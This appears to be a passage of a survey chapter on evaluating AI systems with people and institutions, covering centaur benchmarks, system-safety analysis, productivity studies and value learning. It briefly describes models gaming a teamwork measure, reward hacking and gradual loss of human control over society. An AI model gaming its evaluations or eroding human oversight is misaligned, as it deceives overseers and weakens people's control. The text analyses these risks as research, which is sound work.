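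*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on seven work tasks, in which each model either did the work itself or wrote guidance for a weaker model that then did it. A panel of models judged the outputs blind. On five of the seven tasks, the model that was best at doing the work did not give the best guidance, and the rankings for the two roles were only modestly correlated. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no guidance than with guidance from any of the models. This is still an evaluation of AI alone, because a model took the place of a human worker, who might have asked questions or ignored bad advice. Even so, the result suggests that doing a task and helping with it are partly separate skills.

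### Whether benchmarks steer developers towards replacing people

The machine that works best alone is sometimes not the best assistant, so supporters of joint tests worry about what developers will build. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab page, Haupt argues that researchers who measure models on human tasks will improve the models at those tasks and not at working with people. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to the economy. Technology that complements workers tends to raise their productivity and can raise their wages, whereas technology that substitutes for them can eliminate their jobs or lower the pay for their skills. Economists usually attribute the choice between the two to prices and policy. Kulveit and colleagues add the habits of AI research, such as leaderboards and publication norms, and think researchers can change benchmarks themselves.

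Developers compete on benchmarks, so the tests probably influence what they build. It is harder to show that the tests push the technology towards replacing people. Commercial demand might have the same effect even with different benchmarks, and neither position paper measures how much of the effect is due to the tests. One figure in Kulveit and colleagues' own paper is slight evidence against such a push. Anthropic's automatic classification of how people use its models counted 52% of tasks as augmenting the user, up from 47% in 2025, although standalone benchmarks remained the norm. The figure covers only one company's users and cannot show what would have happened with other tests, but a rise is not what one would expect if benchmarks strongly pushed the technology towards replacement.

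Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, question the economic step in this argument. Research that aims to automate one task can often help people with other tasks, or with their jobs as a whole. A program that takes over a doctor's note-taking, for example, may leave her more time for patients. *The Turing Transformation* argues that the effect on inequality depends more on whose tasks the machine takes over than on whether it automates at all. If so, a benchmark for full automation could still lead to tools that help many workers.

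The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) gives a reason for concern even if this objection is correct. A tool built to automate a task that falls short also tends to be a bad collaborator, because it can interfere with the expertise of the person who has to prevent a disaster when it fails. Woods's circuit designer was in this position. A standalone score of 95% shows that the machine fails on 5% of cases, but not whether anyone using it can still handle those cases.

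### Objections to joint tests, and what their supporters concede

Kulveit and colleagues argue that evaluators need measures they can take from session records, because the methods of human-computer interaction, which some machine-learning researchers may think they could simply borrow, do not scale to a public leaderboard. Evaluators would first have to show that these measures are valid. If users often override a machine, for example, they may be catching its errors or ignoring good advice. The problem becomes more serious if developers train models on such a measure, since a model could learn to produce the signs of good teamwork without working well with users. Kulveit and colleagues regard this kind of training as the part of their programme most foreign to human-computer interaction.

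They do not think researchers need to solve the measurement problem before starting, because strong benchmarks would give developers a reason to improve teamwork. This argument is partly circular, since a strong benchmark needs valid measures. It works better in a field such as software engineering, where they propose to begin, because evaluators can count the problems a team has solved and check the quality of its code regardless of how they rate the collaboration.

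Others object that good collaboration is subjective, since one user may like a machine that asks many questions while another may want it to just do the task. Kulveit and colleagues answer that researchers can break collaboration down into observable behaviour, such as the share of errors the team detects, and use established questionnaires for the rest. They would also vary the measures with the type of work. A sense of flow matters when two programmers write code together, but someone supervising an automatic system mainly needs to stay attentive and notice errors.

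This makes the parts of collaboration measurable but doesn't settle how much each should count. A user may enjoy a tool that makes her decisions worse, or dislike one that makes her check her work. An evaluator who combines satisfaction and accuracy into one score has to make a value judgement about how to weight them, as assessors do when they grade triage advice. Separate scores would at least let a hospital or an employer apply its own weights.

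Neither position paper proposes abolishing standalone tests. Haupt and Brynjolfsson ask only that researchers "increasingly" use centaur evaluations. Kulveit and colleagues accept that self-driving cars need standalone tests. They point out, however, that people are still involved, since human drivers share the road, operators monitor fleets and, in some cars, a driver has to take over when the system reaches its limits. A standalone test can measure how often the car reaches those limits, but a joint test is needed to find out whether a driver who has not touched the wheel for an hour can take over in time.

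## The case for assessing the organisation and society around them

In 2018 an Uber car under automated control struck and killed a person with a bicycle whom its system had failed to recognise. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to take over in such a case, with negligent homicide. Testing the car and driver together might have shown that she was unlikely to react in time, but it would not have shown why the company relied on a human backup. Engineers had already known since the 1980s that people lose track of what is happening when they are not actively in control.

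Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, call a person in her position a "moral crumple zone", a term from earlier research for someone who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of model performance.) They argue that even the person and the machine together are too small a unit to assess, because safety depends on how people, machines, rules and incentives interact.

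An organisation can also have good evidence of a danger and fail to act on it. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's stress test showed that rising interest rates would reduce the value of the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed. Kroll and colleagues see the same danger in AI companies whose managers release products that have failed a safety test. The warning signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face incident fit this pattern.

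The historical cases cited for this view are mostly disasters, so they cannot show how often rushed or secretive organisations avoid accidents. They show that a bad organisation can cause an accident despite good components and good warnings, but they are weaker evidence that the organisation usually matters more than the model.

### System-safety analysis

Engineers once assessed a system's safety by estimating how likely each part was to fail. The field of system safety, in which the engineer Nancy Leveson has been influential, starts from the observation that accidents also happen when every part works as specified. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a subsystem's record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences, and fatal accidents followed.

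Leveson's STAMP model treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts ask who or what can act on each part of the system, and what information comes back. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) describes a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen that can illustrate these steps. In it, an AI model predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds. A warning gives control room operators time to trigger safety barriers before an automatic emergency shutdown.

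1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent. Here these are deaths, injuries and damage to the ship or the terminal. The company might add the cost of unnecessary shutdowns.
2. They identify the hazards, meaning conditions that lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. The hazard here is a flammable cloud of hydrogen near people. The analysts don't wait for a spark, because nobody can be sure of preventing one.
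3. They draw the control structure. The model warns the operators, the operators control the barriers, and sensors report on the gas. Managers decide on training, staffing and how quickly ships must be fuelled. They learn about problems in the control room only if operators report them. A regulator sets rules for the managers and depends on their reports in turn.
4. They look for unsafe control actions, which include acting wrongly, acting too late and failing to act. An operator may ignore a correct warning because the last five were false. If the model misses a leak, an operator who has come to rely on it may not check the sensors. A manager who rewards fast fuelling makes both mistakes more likely.

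The analysts can then change the design. In STAMP, the first choice is to remove a hazard altogether, for example by keeping people away from the area during fuelling. If that is impossible, the company could require a report on every ignored warning, so that managers find out what effect their targets are having.

A joint test in a simulator could measure how well the trained operators respond to the model's warnings. It would probably miss the effects of their manager's targets and of months of false alarms, unless the evaluators reproduced those conditions.

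Flehmig and colleagues wanted to include these influences in the standard calculation of risk, which lists possible accidents with their likelihoods and consequences. In the standards and research they reviewed, they found no formula that explicitly represented how people, technology and organisation interact. They propose a multiplier between 0 and 2, which is below 1 when these elements fit together well and above 1 when they don't. It would depend on how transparent the AI is, how competent the operators are and how strong the safety culture is.

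They compared the basic hydrogen design with one that also monitors the AI and checks its input data. A conventional calculation typically counts such additions as reducing risk, whereas the multiplier also depends on whether the operators and the organisation are ready for them. The comparison is qualitative, so it doesn't show that two assessors would choose the same number. The proposal also fits awkwardly with Leveson's approach, since STAMP was developed partly because the probabilities used in the standard calculation are difficult to estimate.

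Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP but leave open how well it will work for AI. Engineers can usually write down the procedure a conventional control system follows, whereas an AI model learns its behaviour from examples. An analyst can still ask what happens if the model gives no warning, but may find it much harder to predict when that will happen.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses ideas from system safety to divide AI evaluation into three layers. It illustrates them with misinformation, as the table shows, and suggests who is best placed to do most of the work at each layer.

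| Layer | What evaluators examine | Question about misinformation | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its technical parts | Does it produce false statements? | Model developer |
| Human interaction | People using the system | Do users believe them? | Developer of the application |
| Systemic impact | The institutions, economy or environment around it | Does public trust in shared media fall? | Governments and other outside bodies |

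Evaluators can work on all the layers at once. An evaluation at the systemic layer can cover a single clinic rather than a whole society, for example by studying how an AI system changes care there. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that few assessed human interaction or systemic impact.

The framework has since spread into neighbouring research, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) applies it to language technology. Progress on the missing tests has been slower. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) found no valid and reliable evaluations for many questions about safety in real use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) still described many safety evaluations as static tests of a model's behaviour in isolation. Some of the gap may be unavoidable before release. The *International AI Safety Report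 2026* (2026) notes that certain faults, such as an agent's reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

### Value alignment as a property of systems

The same reasoning applies to values. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) argues that the goal is a fair or just system, and that perfectly aligned individual machines would not guarantee one. It recommends mapping the chain of decisions in an institution. In criminal justice, that chain includes police surveillance, pretrial detention, sentencing and parole, and algorithms may advise at several points.

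In one example from child welfare, researchers gave caseworkers a model that identified high-risk cases more accurately than existing practice, but the caseworkers overrode it more often than was justified. A good test of the model and caseworkers together could have found this problem, so an example from policing makes a stronger case for studying the whole institution.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. An algorithm sends the next patrol to the district with more recorded crime. The patrol finds an offence there, the record rises to 12, and the algorithm sends the following patrol to the same place. Offenders in that district become much more likely to be caught than people who commit the same offences in the other, even though the algorithm applies the same rule to both. Osoba and colleagues cite simulation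 studies in which predictive policing produced runaway feedback of this kind.

A designer who knew about the loop might be able to fix it by adjusting the algorithm to account for where the police had already looked. But she would have to study how the police collect their data to discover the problem. Osoba and colleagues add that looking at the wider system offers other remedies, such as better oversight and compensation for people harmed by an imperfect algorithm.

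Later work has extended the idea of system-level alignment. Flehmig and colleagues treat alignment as a shared property of a machine, its operators and their organisation, and try to quantify it. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), studies feedback loops in which models, people and institutions shape one another's values. Johnson proposes that evaluators describe those values without ranking them on a single scale. This makes the influences visible, but a hospital or a court would still have to decide which values it wanted.

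### Benefits that fade further from the user

Programmers leave records of nearly everything they do, so researchers can follow the benefit of AI from the individual to the company and its customers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

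He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer began using AI. To account for general trends, they also tracked developers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and kept growing as they gained experience. The company approached its target in April 2026. Because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, He and colleagues are confident that AI raised output but less certain by how much.

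The extra output put more pressure on reviewers. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and more of their reviews were approvals without comment. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did. Developers withdrew or repaired merged changes at about the same rates as before, so these measures show no sign that quality fell. But code review also spreads knowledge among developers, and counting withdrawn changes cannot show whether developers still understand one another's code.

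He et al. did not measure how much finished software reached customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang traced the gains further towards release in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper from May 2026. They combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with data on their AI use, and compared developers who adopted the tools with similar developers who had not. Coding activity, measured by the number of saved changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

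Activity rose by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. According to MIT Sloan's September account of the work, downloads and user reviews did not rise correspondingly either.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links, the stages of production where human effort holds up the rest. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Let A be AI effort and H human effort, give them equal weight, and start both at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard economic formula becomes

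output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A doubles while H stays at 1, output rises by about 21%. However large A becomes, output cannot rise by more than 26% unless people also do more. The equal weights are an assumption, but the limit explains how a very large gain in coding could lead to a small gain in releases.

Other explanations may account for part of the gap. Developers who use agents may save their work more often and in smaller steps, which would inflate measured activity. Total app use may also stay flat because people have limited time for apps, even if the new ones are better. Still, a joint test of one programmer with one coding agent would measure the gain where it is largest. A company that multiplied this gain by its number of programmers would greatly overestimate what it could deliver.

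### Cooperation and human influence

Machines can also change how people work with one another. Suppose a new programmer puts all her questions to a chatbot instead of an experienced colleague. The answers are accurate and quick, so she and the chatbot do well when tested together. But the colleague never learns what newcomers find confusing, and she and the colleague hardly know each other when an emergency requires them to work together. The chatbot does what its user wants, so it counts as aligned in the usual sense. "Social alignment" refers to the further question of whether it leaves people able and willing to cooperate.

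Financial trading offers a partial precedent. Traders on an exchange floor dealt repeatedly with people they knew, so favours and reputations mattered. Electronic markets replaced many of these relationships with anonymous orders, but also admitted people who could never have traded on the floor. AI could have similarly mixed effects on other workplaces, though this is still largely conjecture. An employer could begin to test this by recording how often colleagues consult one another before and after a new system arrives.

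*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. It applies the term "alignment" to economies and states as well as machines, meaning how far a system satisfies what people want. People influence economies and states deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because they are needed. An economy cannot run without workers, and a state cannot easily ignore the citizens whose taxes fund it.

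If AI takes over more of the work, people lose some of this influence. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that don't. Workers who lose their wages have less to spend, so the economy responds less to their wishes. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. It could redistribute the profits, but people would then depend on the state just as their influence over it weakened. *Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that humanity could permanently lose control of its future in this way, even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. If so, tests of individual AI systems and their users could all give good results while the danger grew.

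The argument describes a possible future, and several of its steps are open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption. Kroll and colleagues, who support system safety, reject a focus on hypothetical future AI because it draws attention away from harm in existing systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes the scenario more seriously and traces a path from widespread use of AI, through lost jobs, to people who cannot afford basic needs. No single agent or event causes this outcome, so much of the work of preventing it would fall to those who manage AI's place in society.

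The software studies offer evidence both for and against this argument. If AI is a poor substitute for human effort, as Demirer and colleagues estimate, people remain necessary and keep some influence. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review overtook human review within months of the new target. The volume of work was enough to give engineers less say over the code, without anyone having to decide that they should have less.

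### Where the system ends

One objection is that this approach has no natural limit. An operator's mistake may depend on her manager's decision, the manager's decision on a competitor's, and the competitor's on investors or the law. The unit of assessment could grow until nobody can measure it and nobody is responsible for it. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its environment is hard to fix.

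System-safety analysts reply that they set the boundary according to the losses they have chosen, and include as much of the organisation and its surroundings as they need to trace how those losses could happen. If the loss is an explosion during fuelling, the analysis should include a contract that penalises the terminal for delays, because the penalty may lead operators to ignore a warning. It can leave out the effect of the new fuel on jobs in the oil industry. A trade union that counted unemployment as a loss would need an analysis with a different boundary.

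The reply works for a specific loss such as an explosion, but much less well for the loss of human influence over society, because almost any institution could contribute to that. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes some measures, including AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, but it also says that researchers often lack an outside standard for judging how well a society serves its people. A rise in these measures would show that AI was doing more, but not at what point people had lost control.

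Choosing which losses to consider is also a value judgement, and those who make it may have an interest in the answer. Kroll and colleagues recall that car manufacturers once described safety as a matter of road design and driver behaviour, which kept the design of the car out of the discussion. Choices made in good faith can also go wrong. The developers of a US healthcare model were concerned about bias, but they used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate how ill the patient was. Less money had been spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Assessors who checked only how accurately it predicted costs could have missed the problem, while those who started from the loss that mattered, sick patients going without care, would have had reason to question the use of costs.

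Some effects on an organisation can be measured, as the software studies show. In one, researchers tracked a company for 28 months and found a comparison group inside it. But they could do this only because the tools were already in use, and a developer has to decide whether to release a system before such data exist. Serious accidents are also hard to assess. A fuelling terminal that has had no explosion may be safe or just lucky, and it could take many years to tell which. Its managers would learn more, and sooner, from records of near misses and ignored warnings.

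## Can human values be passed to a machine?

Every assessment described so far needs someone to decide what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable. If people could pass all of these judgements to a machine, it could make them with nobody present, and an assessor could test the machine by itself. If people can pass on only some of them, a person has to supply the rest while the machine works, so the assessor has to test the person and the machine together.

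A machine can serve a person's values without having them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. The robot should learn that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. Passing values to a machine therefore means getting it to act on what people want or consider good, including in situations that nobody has shown it.

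### Learning from demonstrations and from feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that designers attach to what happens. Designers can easily choose the wrong numbers. If they reward a robot vacuum cleaner each time it cleans up dirt, its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches what a person does and infers which reward she is pursuing, so nobody has to write the reward by hand. This can work better than copying her. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues point out in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) that a machine that has learned from someone's meals at home that she dislikes spinach can predict what she will avoid in a restaurant.

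The inference usually follows Bayes' rule. If R is a possible reward and ζ is the observed behaviour, then

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R).

The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward, calculates how likely the person's behaviour would be under each, and updates the probabilities. This requires a theory of how people turn wants into actions. A common theory is that people are "noisily rational", meaning they usually choose the better option and make fewer mistakes when the difference in value is large. With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are e^(βd), where d is that difference and β is how reliably the person chooses.

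Suppose a patient chooses to stay at home rather than go to hospital nine times out of ten. The odds are 9 to 1, so βd is about 2.2. The strength of her preference for home, d, is then about 2.2 if β is 1, but 1.1 if β is 2. Her choices alone therefore don't show whether she has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or has a mild preference and chooses carefully.

Developers of language models rely heavily on feedback, in which people or other models compare two answers to the same request. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied what else such training changes. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and found enough public preference data for 49 of them. For each of these, they trained separate copies of four models on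 4,000 pairs of answers in which one answer clearly fitted the value better. They then gave the models scenarios in which two values called for different actions, and used another model to score the results.

Their measure is the share of the remaining gap that training closes. If a model acted on honesty in 60% of relevant scenarios before training on kindness and in 70% afterwards, the training closed a quarter of the 40-point gap on honesty. Training on a value consistently moved the models towards it, which is encouraging. It also changed how they acted on other values, and the written descriptions of the values were almost no help in predicting which ones. The similarity of two descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. The similarity of the models' internal activity when applying the two values had a correlation of 0.45,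 which is better but still well below the maximum of about 0.89 possible for this kind of comparison.

A developer who adds "empathy" to a list of values cannot tell from the word what else the model will learn. Liu and colleagues cite work in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Standalone tests are well suited to finding such side effects if they cover many more values than the one the developer meant to train.

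### Why behaviour alone does not fix the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is much broader than telling careless people from careful ones. They describe a person by her reward R and her "planner" p, which turns the reward into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she does in every situation, so p(R) = π. A machine can observe the policy but not the planner or the reward.

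For any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Watching what someone does therefore cannot rule out any reward.

Suppose a patient can stay at home or go to hospital, and always stays at home. Three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of home | Value of hospital | How she chooses | What would help her |
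|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the better option | Care at home |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the worse option | Going to hospital |
| Fixed habit, with no reward | 0 | 0 | Stays at home regardless | Neither option is better for her |

More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already has complete information about what she would do in every situation. If the hospital offered her a private room and she still refused, all three explanations could account for that too.

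The machine has no safe option either. She loses a point if it keeps her at home and she is anti-rational, or if it takes her to hospital and she is rational. If it flips a coin, she loses half a point on average whether she is rational or anti-rational, and no other rule has a smaller worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest loss that any behaviour could cause.

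Occam's razor, the rule scientists often use to choose the simplest theory that fits, gives almost no reason to prefer the rational explanation of the patient to the anti-rational one, even though the anti-rational one seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A programmer can turn the rational explanation into the anti-rational one by adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, which cancel each other out and make the program hardly any longer.

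The habit may be simpler than both, because its program needs only her policy and a reward of zero. A program for the true explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the same policy and also separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes.

The argument about minus signs is a proof, as long as the programming language can express such basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the habit, and they support this with evidence about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to specify the size of each of these errors.

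People nevertheless judge one another's wishes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, which the paper calls "normative assumptions". One might be that a person who complains about her own decision probably thinks it was a mistake. Asking the patient what she wants also assumes that she usually means what she says. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a machine with a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data.

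Their result means that people have to put something into the machine besides a record of behaviour, though not necessarily more than once. If a developer built in good assumptions at the start, the machine could learn without further help. But the developer could not tell whether the assumptions were good by checking how well the machine predicts the patient's choices, since all three explanations predict the same choices.

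### A game in which only the human knows the reward

A person who knows that a machine is learning from her can teach it as well as let it watch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game between a human and a robot, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Both players act, see what the other does, and receive the same reward, which depends on a number θ that stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns.

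In the paper's example, each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. At the start, the robot treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acted alone, she would do best to make two staples. The robot expects this, so when it sees two staples it concludes only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is 0.25, a strong preference for staples, so it makes 90 of them. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally.

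| She makes | Value to her | The robot makes | Value to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 on her own move by making one paperclip and one staple, but gains 4.10 on the robot's. An evaluator who scored her move separately would count it as a small mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that, in some games, the human's best action in isolation is not the best for the pair. When both players adapt to each other, she should make one of each whenever θ, the weight she places on paperclips relative to staples, is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

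They also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. An expert demonstration went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration visited other good places too, and the robot did better afterwards. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster method of solving such games that does not require a fully rational human. In the paper's larger problems, the simulated human still taught, and the robot gained by treating her actions as teaching.

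The theorem is a good reason to assess teacher and learner together during learning, but a weaker reason to continue afterwards, since the robot in the office-supplies game works alone once it has learned. The researchers also assume that the human knows exactly what she wants and that θ never changes. To calculate the best pair of strategies, they further assume that both players can follow an agreed plan, which they concede is infeasible in reality.

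### Conditions under which transfer works

A machine learns values more reliably if it has a sound model of human error. In the navigation task, the robot did best when it expected the human to be fairly rational but not perfect. It could learn nothing from her actions if it expected them to be random, and if it expected perfection, too many rewards fitted the same route. Real mistakes are also systematic. To a machine that treats them as random noise, someone who means to save money but spends her whole salary every month will look like someone who doesn't want savings.

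The machine and the person also need to share concepts. In an example from Rane and colleagues, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through a building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows this will wrongly conclude that she prefers fast food.

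Rane and colleagues reproduced this mistake in simulated mazes with shortcuts that some walkers did not notice. A walker who preferred the pink goal but missed the shortcuts could reach it in only one of three mazes. A program that inferred only her reward concluded, confidently and wrongly, that she preferred the yellow goal. A second program that also inferred whether she understood the shortcuts got her preference right. When 100 people watched the same routes, their judgements were much closer to those of the second program.

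The possible loss from such a misunderstanding grows quickly as the machine plans further ahead. Let γ be the weight of a reward one step in the future compared with the same reward now. Rane and colleagues' bound on the loss is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², which is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. Their remedy works well in a maze with only one thing to misunderstand. In a hospital, a patient and a machine could differ over what counts as urgent, risky or normal, and a designer would have to anticipate each difference. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that developers must align concepts before they can even attempt to align values.

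A related condition is that the machine judges similarity the way people do. If a robot is penalised for stealing sweets, its owner wants it to avoid other thefts without being penalised for each one first. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this idea with 50 short descriptions of actions. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were. A simple learning program then chose actions, using a language model's judgements of which were alike, and received the moral ratings as its reward. After 1,000 rounds with half of the actions, it chose among the other half with no further feedback.

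The more closely the language model's judgements of similarity matched people's, the fewer immoral actions the program took while learning and the better it did on unseen actions. The pattern held for ratings of fairness, honesty and other values, with one exception. For ratings of how difficult an action was, human-like judgements gave no significant advantage on unseen actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on the rater's abilities.

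That exception suggests a limit on the other results. The program learned ratings averaged over 20 people, all English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the experiment is better evidence about values that people share than about those of one person. Wynn and colleagues call similar representations "helpful (although not sufficient)". Liu and colleagues found that different language models represent the 66 values in much the same way, with an average correlation of 0.84, though models that agree with one another can still differ from people.

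Values are also easier to pass to a machine if its job is narrow and the values are stable. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) observe in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that a person may generally put freedom above safety and then reverse the order in a pandemic. General lists of human values are therefore too vague for many practical purposes. They recommend identifying the values that matter in a particular context. A hospital might do this for a system that only schedules operations, but it is harder to do for a general-purpose chatbot, which isn't limited to one context.

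### Hard choices

Even a machine that met all these conditions might face decisions for which people have no settled preference to pass on. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that this happens in hard choices, where the options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Careers as a physician and as an architect might be an example, since each is better in some respects and neither is better overall.

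A small improvement shows how being on a par differs from being equal. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the architect would make that career the better choice, but in a hard choice it doesn't. No single scale of numbers can represent this. Since neither career is better, both must have the same number, and any improvement would then break the tie. Yet the reward function that inverse reinforcement learning is designed to recover is a single scale of numbers.

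According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang said that technologists usually handle trade-offs, such as that between a job candidate's productivity and reliability, in one of two ways. Some use a proxy, such as how closely a CV resembles those of successful employees. Others give each quality a weight and adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. In her view, both approaches ignore the existence of hard choices.

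Chang argues that a machine may toss a coin if it is uncertain or if its options are truly incomparable. In a hard choice, though, nothing about the options themselves would justify a coin toss, so she wants machines to recognise hard choices and bring in a person at that point. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project in which she is developing the idea with a UK grant for AI safety research.

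Some philosophers deny that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and explain hard choices by ignorance or by vagueness in words such as "better". Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees with Chang that there is a problem, and argues that agents designed to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify options that have no common measure. But Wang thinks that keeping a human in the loop is not enough in many decision environments. For instance, a person may be unavailable when an agent works through the night, or too slow when a car has to brake.

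If Chang is right, the person has a permanent role, though only in some decisions. An assessor could test the machine alone to see whether it recognises hard choices that people have already identified, but would need to test the machine and its users together to see what people then do with those choices.

### Values that form late, differ or change

Liscio and colleagues think that people often discover what they value only in a concrete situation. Questionnaires tend to produce incomplete and hypothetical answers, and people's actions seldom reveal their reasons. A patient may honestly say that she wants every possible treatment and feel differently when a doctor describes a particular operation. Before that conversation, she may not have a settled value for a machine to learn.

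Liscio and colleagues propose keeping people involved as a remedy. In their invented consultation on pandemic rules, a software agent detects a difference between the values it has inferred for one citizen and for society, and asks her why she voted for a proposal. Her answer may show that the agent misinterpreted her vote, that its list of values is incomplete or that she really does disagree. She may also change her mind after discussing the rules with others. They offer this as a research agenda and do not test it, so it is unclear how much such questions would improve on a good first guess.

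When people disagree, someone has to decide how to combine their values. Suppose five patients say how many unnecessary trips to hospital they would accept to catch one more emergency, and their answers are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 12. A rule that minimises the total disagreement gives 2. A rule that minimises the largest single disagreement gives 7, halfway between the lowest and highest answers, although no patient said 7. The second rule is also easy to manipulate. If the patient who would accept 12 claims 22, the result becomes 12, whereas the first rule would still give 2.

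A machine can apply either rule, but the patients' answers do not determine which rule is fair. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats this as a matter of governance. A system may have a well-specified objective and be open to inspection, yet still serve one group at another's expense. Testing the machine with one user would not settle this any better than testing it alone, because the disagreement is between users. That disagreement is a reason to assess the institution that chooses the rule and hears complaints about it.

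Values also change over time. A patient who has always avoided hospital may accept more treatment after a grandchild is born. A machine that stopped learning her values before then will keep acting on the old ones. A machine that keeps learning has to work out whether her new choice reflects a new value or a mistake, and her behaviour fits both. It also has to work out whether its own advice caused the change. In their review, McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. Under that definition, one successful test cannot show that a machine will stay aligned.

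### Whether approximate transfer is enough

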